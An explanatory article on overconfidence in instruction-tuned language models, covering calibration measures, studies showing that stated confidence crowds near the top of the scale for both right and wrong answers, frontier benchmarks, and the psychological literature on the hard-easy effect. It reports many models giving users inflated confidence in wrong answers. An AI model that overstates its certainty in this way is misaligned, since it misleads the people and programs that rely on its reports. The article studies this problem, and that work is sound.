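# Why instruction-tuned language models state high confidence in almost every answer

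## How a model's confidence is measured

A language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Companies make assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude by training such a network further to follow instructions. An assistant can answer a question and also give a number for how likely its answer is to be right. People who rely on the answer, and programs that decide whether to act on it, need that number to be low when the answer is doubtful.

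Instruction-tuned models tend to give a few confidence values near the top of the scale, for right and wrong answers alike, and this crowding is called the ceiling. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on several sets of questions. Their mean confidence in their chosen answers was 88%, while 79% of the answers were right. That nine-point gap is an average, which can hide a good deal, so understanding what is wrong with the numbers requires knowing how researchers obtain a confidence from a model and how they score it.

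### The training stages

During pretraining, the network processes a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts it to put high probability on the token that follows. The resulting base model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on how companies train assistants, compares a base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with an assistant. Given the start of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the base model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with state governors, an executive order and scraps of web-page text. The assistant replied to the same words in two sentences.

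Instruction tuning, in the broad sense, is all the training that turns the base model into the assistant. Some authors, including Lambert, use the term only for the first step, supervised fine-tuning (SFT). SFT trains the network to reproduce, token by token, example answers written by people or other models. It uses the same loss function as pretraining, and only the text is different.

Preference training comes next, and it rewards whole answers that people would prefer to others. In its older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, called a reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. Training then favours answers that score well, usually with a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains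 the network directly on the chosen and rejected answers.

Many recent models go through one more training stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards an answer only if it passes an automatic check. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a typical mixture of tasks for this stage: school and competition mathematics problems with known solutions, and instructions whose constraints a program can test.

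Most companies don't publish the details of this sequence, but *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, released the data and the intermediate versions of the network from every stage. Training the larger of the two Olmo 3 models took about 47 days up to the finished base model and about nine more for SFT, DPO and RLVR. Although the tuning is much shorter than pretraining, it accounts for nearly everything a user notices about the model's manner. In their standard form, none of the rewards above compares the model's stated probability with whether the answer was right.

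### Stated confidence and token-probability confidence

There are two main ways to get a confidence out of a model. One is to look at the probabilities it assigns to the words of its answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with multiple-choice questions in roughly the following format:

```
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
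Choices:
 (A) Venus
 (B) Mercury
 (C) Mars
Answer:
```

The prompt ends where the answer should begin. At that point, the network's output layer gives a probability for each possible next token, including the three answer labels, so the researcher can measure confidence without having the model write anything. If the label for Mercury has probability 0.70, the token-probability confidence in that answer is 70%.

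Without the labels, the network would spread its probability over many wordings of the same answer ("Washington", or a longer phrase naming the first US president), and the probability of any single wording would not show how confident it was. Researchers therefore need another method for open questions, such as sampling many answers and counting how often the most common one appears. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, sampled ten answers per question, partly because the companies behind several of their models did not give outsiders the probabilities.

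The other way is to ask. A shortened version of the prompt that Tian and colleagues used would be:

```
Give your best guess for the question below and the probability,
from 0.0 to 1.0, that the guess is right. Write nothing else.
Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
```

When asked for an answer and its confidence, a model might reply "Mercury, 0.95". The 0.95 is its stated confidence, which many papers call verbalized confidence. Researchers can also ask for a phrase and convert it to a number. Tian and colleagues used a survey of 123 people to turn expressions such as "almost certain" into probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) instead assigns seven phrases, from "very low" to "very high", evenly spaced values between 0 and 1.

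A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it assigns to its answer. If a model answers "Mercury" and states a confidence of 0.95, it generates both the answer and the number as text, by assigning probabilities to tokens. It may have assigned "Mercury" a probability of only 0.70.

P(True), a method named by Kadavath and colleagues, falls between the two. The researcher shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the "true" option from the output layer. The model has to judge the answer, as it does when it states a number, but the researcher takes the confidence from the model's probabilities.

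### Four measures and a worked example

Suppose a model answers N questions. Write cᵢ for its confidence in answer i, between 0 and 1, and oᵢ for the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest measure is overconfidence, which Michael and colleagues borrow from psychology:

overconfidence = (mean of cᵢ) − (mean of oᵢ)

Calibration asks for more than matching averages. Answers given 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Expected calibration error (ECE) tests this by sorting the answers into bins by confidence, taking the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps with weights for the number of answers nₘ in each bin m:

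ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (cᵢ − oᵢ)²

The Brier score, where lower is better, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probability. If the true chance of being right is p and the forecaster states a confidence of c, the expected score is p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c². This equals (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when c = p.

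The last measure, AUROC, ignores the level of confidence altogether. Take every pair made of one right answer and one wrong answer, and ask which of the two had the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer had more + half the tied pairs) / (all pairs)

Discrimination is how well a model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. It is commonly measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means no better than chance.

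If a model states 95% confidence in each of ten answers and six are right, its overconfidence is 95 − 60 = 35 points. All ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is the same gap, 0.35. Each right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The total is 3.625, which divided by ten gives a Brier score of 0.3625. The AUROC is 0.5 because all 6 × 4 = 24 pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied.

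If the model instead states 60% confidence in all ten answers, overconfidence and ECE both drop to zero, and the Brier score falls to 0.24. The AUROC stays at 0.5, because a reader still cannot tell from the confidence values which four answers are wrong. The table adds two more cases, in which confidence varies between answers.

| Confidence in the ten answers (six right) | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
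|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for all | 35 points | 0.35 | 0.3625 | 0.50 |
| 60% for all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% for five (four right), 40% for five (two right) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% for the first of these groups, 90% for the second | 32.5 points | 0.325 | 0.336 | 0.71 |

A model's confidence can be too high overall, or it can fail to vary with correctness, and a model can have either fault without the other. Subtracting 35 points from every number in the top row fixes the first fault but not the second. The numbers in the bottom row look almost as bad, but someone with a record of past answers could learn to read 95% as 80% and 90% as 40%, which would give them the useful forecasts of the third row. Such a record wouldn't help with the top row, because the confidence there doesn't vary with correctness.

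Both faults raise the Brier score, so it is a fair summary of them but a poor way to tell them apart. When every answer gets the same confidence, the score equals the squared overconfidence plus a(1 − a), where a is the accuracy. In the top row, that is 0.1225 + 0.24. Recalibration removes the first term, but only discrimination can bring the score below the second.

ECE does not show the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report overconfidence. One of their tests asked models to guess a person's age at death and to state the chance that the guess was close enough. Claude Haiku 3's stated chance averaged 79.8%, while the true chance averaged 53.0%, and its ECE of 0.267 is almost exactly that difference. Claude Sonnet 3.7's mean confidence was 53.1%, close to the true 54.5%, but its ECE was still 0.040 because errors in opposite directions had cancelled in the average.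 ECE also does not measure discrimination. As Tian and colleagues point out, a system that guesses at random between two options and always gives 50% confidence has a perfect ECE.

Figures from different papers are also hard to compare. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used ten bins of equal width, and Michael and colleagues added an eleventh bin for a confidence of exactly 1. The choice of answers to score probably matters more. Michael and colleagues scored multiple-choice questions on the option the model favoured. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a confidence in each of the four options, so three-quarters of the scored answers were wrong by design. A model that gave every option 90% confidence would have an ECE of 0.65 in that set-up. If only its favoured answers were scored and 75% of them were right, its ECE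 would be 0.15.

### The early reports on base and tuned models

The first large studies looked at token probabilities and found that base models were fairly well calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on a wide range of multiple-choice questions. The probabilities that the largest models assigned to answers came close to how often those answers were correct. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. Changing the format by replacing one option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse.

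*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect pretraining to produce roughly calibrated models. Suppose a base model were systematically overconfident, so that scaling down its larger probabilities by a common factor would lower its training loss. Training would already have made this simple adjustment in any sufficiently flexible network, so little error of this kind should remain. This guarantee is weaker than a low ECE because it concerns only a single cut-off between larger and smaller probabilities.

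Kadavath and colleagues also ran what they describe as a quick experiment on a model after RLHF, and its probabilities looked badly miscalibrated. Setting the temperature to 2.5, which means dividing the network's raw scores by 2.5 before turning them into probabilities, largely fixed this on three different tests. With two options, this adjustment lowers a probability of 95% to about 76%. The success of a single constant suggests that RLHF had mainly raised that model's overall level of confidence. The researchers warned that heavier training might cause miscalibration that no such constant could fix.

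A year later, OpenAI's better-known *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) plotted confidence against accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured confidence by the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The base model was "highly calibrated", and the tuned model was significantly worse. OpenAI did not describe its training method in detail, so we cannot tell from the plots which stage was responsible. Tian and colleagues soon found the same decline between the base and chat versions of Meta's Llama 2 70B, whose weights anyone can download.

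Newer work mostly agrees. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six open models and found that tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average and the ECE of token probabilities by about 13. The rise in ECE ranged from two points for Llama 3.1 70B to 32 for Gemma 3 4B. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared the training stages of one family built on Mistral 7B and found that the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. The one exception is *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025), which reports lower ECE and higher AUROC after tuning in Qwen3 under all three methods it tried. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues saw calibration get worse in Qwen3, so the result may well depend on the test and on how confidence is measured.

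These comparisons mostly concern token probabilities, but users of an assistant see its stated confidence. Stated confidence looked better calibrated in 2023, when Tian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.068 on trivia questions, compared with 0.140 for its token probabilities. But on questions built around common misconceptions, even the stronger GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.350. The puzzle is why a network that starts out with fairly well calibrated probabilities states high confidence in almost every answer once it becomes an assistant.

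## How often models give the same high number

A mean confidence of 88% could come from numbers spread between 60% and 100% or from 88% on every answer, so finding out whether a model repeats the same high number requires counting how often each number comes up. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) did this count for seven instruction-tuned models that anyone can download. The models came from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families and had 3 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

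### Seven small models on trivia questions

Each model answered the same 524 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. Each model had to give an answer and then a confidence from 0 to 100. Cacioli had publicly registered his hypotheses and cut-offs in advance. He predicted that, averaged over the models, more than 60% of answers would have a confidence of 95% or higher.

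The figure was 91.7%. It ranged from 72.4% to 96.8% across the seven models, six of which were above 87%. Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B never stated a confidence below 50% in more than 500 answers. Five of the models got between 59% and 76% of the questions right, so many of these near-certain answers were wrong.

The AUROC was nevertheless above chance in all seven models, from 0.527 for Qwen2.5 3B to 0.683 for Llama 3.1 8B. A simple case shows how this fits with a ceiling. Suppose that all answers at the ceiling are tied and that only wrong answers ever fall below it. If a fraction f of the wrong answers does so, then

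AUROC = f + (1 − f)/2 = 0.5 + f/2

On this assumption, an AUROC of 0.527 means that the model gives lower confidence to about 5% of its wrong answers, and 0.683 means about 37%. It gives the rest of its wrong answers the same confidence as its right answers.

When Cacioli averaged confidence over the seven models, easier questions tended to get higher mean confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The models seem to have some information about which questions are hard, but the stated number reflects it too rarely to help much with any single answer.

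### Validity before calibration

Cacioli calls a signal like this invalid, which he distinguishes from miscalibrated. The idea comes from clinical personality questionnaires. Before reading the scores, a psychologist checks whether the person answered meaningfully. If someone ticked "true" for every item, the form holds no information about their personality, so changing the scoring can't recover any.

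His screen needs only the confidence values and a record of which answers were right. It splits confidence at 50% into high and low. A model fails at once if it uses fewer than three different values, or if more than 95% of its answers fall on one side of the split. Otherwise the screen computes two shares:

L = share of wrong answers with high confidence

F = share of right answers with low confidence

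A model fails if L, the share of its wrong answers with high confidence, is at least 0.95, because at most one wrong answer in twenty then has low confidence. It also fails if F, the share of its right answers with low confidence, is at least 0.50 or clearly larger than 1 − L. In the latter case, low confidence is more common on right answers than on wrong ones. The screen uses confidence intervals so that a model does not fail because of a few unlucky answers, and a model gets no verdict when there are too few answers to judge.

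Cacioli expected at least four of the seven models to fail, and all seven did. In five models, between 95% and 99% of the wrong answers had high confidence. In the other two, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, every wrong answer had high confidence.

The case for putting validity first is that recalibration can only replace each stated value with another. If every answer has the same value, recalibration corrects the average confidence but leaves the AUROC at 0.5.

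This is correct for a constant, but the split at 50% makes the screen stricter than the argument requires. It would reject the model in the earlier worked example that stated only 95% or 90%, because both values are above 50%, even though the difference between them was informative. Llama 3.1 8B may be a real example. It failed the screen with an AUROC of 0.683, while the models that passed in Cacioli's earlier work averaged 0.624. A verdict of "invalid" is therefore good evidence that nobody should use the numbers as they stand, for example to hold back every answer below 50%, but weaker evidence that they contain no useful information.

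The study is also narrow. Cacioli tested only trivia, with one numeric prompt (a second prompt, with ten verbal categories, mostly disrupted the answers themselves). He ran compressed copies of the models, which store each weight in fewer bits to fit on a home graphics card. He also used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token. A model that assigned 60% probability to "95" and 40% to "70" would write 95 every time, so greedy decoding may account for some of the crowding.

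The one base model in the study stated no confidence level when prompted to continue the text. Cacioli dropped the hypothesis that depended on that model before registering his plan. His results show a ceiling in tuned models' confidence but can't show that tuning caused it.

### Stated confidence against token probabilities

In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 30 open models, both base and tuned, from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They got the base models to state a confidence by showing them two solved examples that each ended with a stated confidence.

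Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options and covered subjects from grammar to general knowledge. The models rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared this rating with the token probability of the chosen option. For the two tasks with open answers, the researchers sampled five answers to each question, grouped them by meaning, and computed the semantic entropy, which is high when the answers have many different meanings.

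For the tasks with fixed options, Zhang and colleagues averaged token probability and stated confidence over each combination of task, model and prompt. Among base models, combinations with higher token probabilities had somewhat higher stated confidence, with a correlation of 0.26. Among tuned models, the correlation was −0.005.

This figure compares averages between settings, so it doesn't show that a tuned model's stated confidence is unrelated to its token probabilities. Across answers within a setting, the correlation between the two averaged 0.172 in tuned models and 0.118 in base models, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Both correlations are weak. At 0.172, one measure accounts for about 3% of the variance in the other. Similarly, in Cacioli's seven models, token probabilities explained a median of 6% of the variance in stated confidence.

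The ceiling is probably one reason the correlations are so low. In tuned models, token probabilities often cluster near 1 while stated confidence clusters near the top of its scale, and two quantities that hardly vary cannot track each other closely. Zhang and colleagues found higher correlations where stated confidence was more spread out, but they also found larger gaps between the two measures there, so using more of the scale doesn't make a model's numbers accurate.

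Base and tuned models differed more clearly in calibration. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.287 in tuned models and 0.191 in base models. Some of this difference may come from the prompts. The examples shown to the base models had confidences of 4 to 6 out of 10, which could well have lowered the confidence those models stated. The prompt for the tuned models used a score of 2 to show the format, but the tuned models often reported higher confidence.

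Stated confidence can help when combining many answers, even if it is a weak signal. In a small additional test, Zhang and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each vote by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

The large commercial models vary much more. Scale Labs' long-running *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard uses 2,500 expert-level questions, and each model states its confidence along with its answer. The leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error, which is like ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root. It is therefore never smaller than the ECE for the same bins.

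When the test came out in early 2025, models got fewer than 10% of the questions right and had calibration errors above 80 points. In late November 2026, the leading entry got 54.8% right, with a calibration error of 39 points. The runner-up got 46.5% right, but its error was smaller, at 20 points.

Part of this improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. A model that states 97% confidence in every answer has an error of 89 points if it gets 8% right, and 51 points if it gets 46% right. Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures are very close to the second case, at 46.4% right with an error of 51 points, according to Scale's May 2026 results listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

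The leaderboard doesn't give mean confidence, but we can calculate an upper limit. Mean confidence exceeds accuracy by at most the ECE, which is no larger than the calibration error Scale reports. Adding that error to accuracy gives a maximum of about 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it could have stated at least 95% confidence in every answer. The maximum is 83% for Claude Opus 4.7, 82% for GPT-5.4 Pro and 67% for November's runner-up. If these three models had stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of answers, as Cacioli's small models did, their mean confidence would be at least 87%. They must therefore have stated such high confidence less often, at least on questions this hard.

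Scale Labs and its partners accepted a question only if several leading models of the time failed on it. This filter selected for confident mistakes and probably made the earliest models look worse than they would have on an ordinary set of hard questions.

### Where the ceiling is weak or absent

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found one model with no ceiling to speak of, Claude Opus 4.6. They put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Opus 4.6 used the full range of the scale, and the answers to which it gave higher confidence were right more often. It got 76% right with an ECE of 0.069, and it was slightly underconfident on all four types of question.

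Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103. A model with the same accuracy that stated 76% for every answer would score 0.76 × 0.24 = 0.182, so Opus 4.6 must have stated higher confidence, on average, when it was right than when it was wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same Brier score, and GPT-5 was close behind at 0.117. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.213, about what it would have scored by stating its average accuracy for every answer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did far worse, at 0.367. It was right 55% of the time, and nearly all its stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

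The test makes low numbers easier to give. A quarter of the questions concern things the model cannot know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The prompt also explains that 25 means a random guess among the four options. A model can do much better just by recognising the impossible questions.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave the flagship models of six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented financial documents, with three attempts at each question. The models searched the folder with software tools, then gave an answer and their confidence in it. When the folder held only the relevant documents, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol stated at least 90% confidence in every answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's confidence averaged 99.9%, and it was right 85% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% and was right 83% of the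 time.

Sánchez then added irrelevant documents, which made the answers harder to find. The table gives the results for answers with a numeric confidence. The AUROC values are calculated from his counts in four confidence bands, with answers in the same band treated as ties.

| Model | Answers at 90% or more | Mean confidence in those | Right in those | Right among the rest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
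| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96% | 98.4% | 81% | 1 of 5 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90% | 99.0% | 80% | 1 of 11 | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82% | 97.4% | 78% | 12 of 22 | 0.60 |
| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 93.1% | 92% | 21 of 37 | 0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 93.5% | 89% | 23 of 37 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 94.0% | 93% | 20 of 47 | 0.85 |

The confidence scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro cluster heavily near the top of the scale. Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Claude Fable 5 also give high scores most of the time, but those answers are right nearly as often as the scores imply, and these three models give lower scores to many of their mistakes.

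GPT-5.6 Sol's consistently high confidence does no harm when the questions are easy. On a separate set of questions about charts, its mean confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy was 97.1%. On the financial documents, its confidence was almost the same, but its accuracy was at least 14 points lower.

The automatic grader rejected some correct answers, for instance when a model wrote a date in an unexpected form, so the true overconfidence is probably smaller than the table shows. In the harder condition, models gave a confidence of at least 80% for 72% of their wrong answers, and a provisional regrading lowered this to about half. The grading does not affect how closely GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence numbers cluster. With only 41 questions, small differences between models mean little.

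The task can matter as much as the model. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could judge an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher when the model was wrong. Some models were consistently more confident than others, so the number was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right.

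Results were better in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, and state a probability for each. They removed 13 after an audit and had the model attempt the other 87. The AUROC was 0.714, even though the selection rule limited the probabilities to 50% or higher.

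Models are also overconfident when asked before they start a task. *Blind Spots* (2026) had models predict their success on two sets of command-line tasks from the descriptions alone, and all of them were overconfident on both sets. On the easier set, GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, was overconfident by 13 points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5 9B by 38.

The models in these tests came out before GPT-6, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, and their successors may not be better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, for example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a worse Brier score than either of the Gemini 2.5 models. Models can also express doubt by declining to answer. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 does this less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions it has to answer from memory, and that it gives both more right answers and more wrong ones.

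## Why overconfidence grows with difficulty, in people and in models

GPT-5.6 Sol stated almost the same confidence on hard questions about financial documents as on easy questions about charts, so it was clearly overconfident only on the hard ones. Psychologists have known of a similar pattern in people since the 1970s and have argued for decades about whether it reveals anything about human judgment. Most of their arguments also apply to language models.

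### The pattern in people

In the standard experiment, a person chooses between two answers to a general-knowledge question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and then states a confidence between 50% (a guess) and 100% (certainty). In typical results given by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), people who stated 70% were right about 60% of the time, and people who stated 90% were right about 75% of the time. Even when people said they were certain, they were wrong about 20% of the time, and they were confident enough to risk money on those answers.

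Lichtenstein and Fischhoff had used this two-choice task in a 1977 paper, *Do those who know more also know more about how much they know?* People who knew more tended to be more confident, and training on an unfamiliar task improved both their accuracy and their confidence judgements. Overall, though, people were rather insensitive to how much they knew. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) summarises the main result, which is that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% of the answers right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

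### A judge who always says 90%

Suppose a judge states 90% confidence in every answer, whatever the question, and takes four tests of different difficulty.

| Answers right | Stated confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | +40 points |
| 70% | 90% | +20 points |
| 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 98% | 90% | −8 points |

A judge who ignores the questions and always states the same confidence becomes one point more overconfident for every point of accuracy lost. This produces a perfect hard-easy effect without any psychological cause.

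The same arithmetic covers less extreme judges. For each test, let d be the share of right answers and f the mean confidence. Fit a straight line through the results of several tests, and let b be the number of points by which f rises for each point that d rises. Since overconfidence is f − d, the overconfidence gained for each point of accuracy lost is

hard-easy slope = 1 − b

If a person or model states the same confidence on every question, overconfidence rises by one point for each point of accuracy lost, a slope of 1. The slope is 0.5 if confidence falls by half a point for each point of accuracy lost, and 0 if it falls by a full point.

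Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, works out exactly when the effect appears. The quantity b equals the correlation between d and f, multiplied by the ratio of their standard deviations across tests. The slope is therefore above zero whenever

corr(d, f) × sd(f) < sd(d)

Any judge meets this condition if their mean confidence varies less from test to test than their accuracy does. So does anyone whose confidence has nothing to do with the questions, such as the undergraduate in Merkle's example who finishes a 45-minute experiment in three minutes.

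The hard-easy slope thus measures how weakly confidence responds to difficulty, without saying why the response is weak. Psychologists have offered several reasons.

### Questions that mislead

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the people who write the questions. On their theory, someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger looks for a cue, such as whether a city has a football team in the top national league. In pairs of West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants where only one city had a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. A person who has learned this regularity from experience chooses the city with the team and feels about 91% sure.

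That confidence is accurate for pairs drawn at random. But quiz writers like surprising facts, so they pick disproportionately many pairs for which the usual cue fails. They might well ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong, but they are unlikely to ask the same about Berlin and Rome. People answering such a quiz are as confident as they would be on ordinary questions, but they get more answers wrong.

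To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues gave 80 students at the University of Konstanz two sets of questions. The first had 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. The students' mean confidence was 66.7%, but they got only 52.9% right, so they were overconfident by almost 14 points. For the second, the researchers drew 25 cities at random from the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked about all 300 pairs. The students got about 72% of these right, and their overconfidence was close to zero.

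The theory also predicts that if the experimenter draws a hard and an easy set of questions in the same unbiased way, from topics that people know from experience, neither set will produce overconfidence and the hard-easy effect will vanish.

Griffin and Tversky replied in 1992 that the city questions were easier than the general-knowledge questions, so the hard-easy effect could explain the whole difference. They had people compare US states on population, voting rate and level of education. People were right 68%, 51% and 49% of the time, respectively, and were overconfident. Griffin and Tversky took this to refute the idea that only badly chosen questions produce overconfidence.

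### Strength and weight of evidence

*Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) summarises Griffin and Tversky's own explanation. Evidence has a strength, which is how extreme it looks, and a weight, which is how much it can be trusted. In a letter of recommendation, the strength is how warm the praise is and the weight is how credible the writer is. People attend to strength and neglect weight, so they are overconfident when the evidence is striking but thin, and underconfident when it is undramatic but plentiful.

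Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and you don't know whether that side is heads or tails. Each head multiplies the odds that the coin favours heads by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5³, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 tosses also leave heads three ahead, so the probability is again 77%. Yet three out of three looks much more convincing than ten out of 17. In Tversky's experiments with problems of this kind, people gave too high a probability when the sample was small and the proportion extreme, and too low when the sample was large and the proportion moderate.

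He and Griffin found the same pattern when people predicted behaviour. Participants played a series of prisoner's dilemma games, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate, and predicted both their own choices and those of someone they had met only briefly. They were overconfident about the other person and slightly underconfident about themselves.

On this account, hard questions are often ones where a person forms a vivid impression from very little knowledge. The account predicts that confidence should still change with the strength of the evidence when difficulty stays the same, which the constant judge does not predict. But outside coin problems, it is hard to say in advance which part of someone's knowledge is strength and which is weight, and Tversky concedes that much real evidence does not divide neatly.

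### Noise in the stated number

Studies of how people revise their opinions found them too cautious, while studies of calibration found them too sure. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) proposes an explanation for this apparent contradiction that requires no bias. It assumes that people form accurate private judgements, and that random error enters when they turn a judgement into a number.

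Suppose a person answers four equally common kinds of question, with a 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% chance of being right depending on the kind. The person privately judges these chances accurately, but adds or subtracts ten points at random when stating a confidence. The answers stated with 100% confidence then all come from the 90% group, so 90% of them are right, and those stated with 50% confidence all come from the 60% group, so 60% of them are right. Sorting the answers by stated confidence therefore shows overconfidence at the top of the scale and underconfidence at the bottom, even though average confidence equals average accuracy.

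Because the confidence scale runs only from 50% to 100%, this noise produces a hard-easy effect. If a person has no idea of the answer, their private judgement is 50%, and an error can only push the stated number up. If they know the answer, an error can only push it down. Very hard questions therefore produce some overconfidence and very easy ones some underconfidence. Juslin and colleagues estimated the standard deviation of the errors in their own data at about 14 points. Errors of that size would produce about six points of overconfidence when half the answers are right, and about six points of underconfidence when all of them are.

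Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence by noise seem to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. The objection looks right in the example above. The noise tilts the curve but leaves the average at zero, so it can't explain why the Konstanz students were 14 points too confident over a whole set. Errors cut off by the end of the scale could explain part of that gap, but probably less than half if the estimate of six points is about right.

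In a related account, the shift towards the middle is a sensible response to ignorance. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, found that people overestimate their scores on hard tasks and underestimate them on easy ones. They propose that people know only roughly how they did, so their estimates fall between that rough impression and what they expected beforehand. A student who usually scores 70% and leaves an exam with a vague sense that it was hard might guess 60% when the true score is 45%. That is 15 points too high, but it may be the best guess the student can make.

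### How much of the effect is an artefact

Juslin and colleagues argued that psychologists had accepted the hard-easy effect too readily, because ordinary statistical effects would produce most of it. Besides the problem at the ends of the scale, they pointed out that studies use the share of right answers to measure difficulty, then subtract the same share from confidence to measure overconfidence. Chance variation in that share therefore creates a hard-easy effect of its own.

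Suppose a perfectly calibrated person takes four tests, has a 75% chance of being right on every question, and states 75% every time. By luck, the person gets 80% right on two tests and 70% right on the other two. The "easy" tests now show five points of underconfidence and the "hard" ones five points of overconfidence. Overconfidence rises by one point for every point that accuracy falls, even though the person is perfectly calibrated and the tests were equally difficult. Merkle shows that when tests differ only in which questions they happened to include, a perfect judge shows this effect in every realistic case, and so does a judge with errors of the size that psychologists have estimated. Only errors many times larger would remove it.

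Juslin and colleagues then collected the studies that used two-choice general-knowledge questions and sorted them by whether the experimenters had drawn the questions at random from a defined class.

| | Questions chosen by the experimenter | Questions drawn at random |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of participants | 95 | 35 |
| Mean confidence | 73% | 73% |
| Answers right | 64% | 72% |
| Overconfidence | 9 points | 1 point |
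| Hard-easy slope | 0.72 | 0.53 |

Mean confidence was the same in both columns and only accuracy differed, as Gigerenzer and colleagues had predicted. Juslin and colleagues also compared hard sets of chosen and random questions, with 65% of the answers right in each, to address the objection that random questions are merely easier. Overconfidence was ten points for chosen questions and five for random ones. The selection of questions therefore affects overconfidence even when difficulty is equal, but does not account for all of it.

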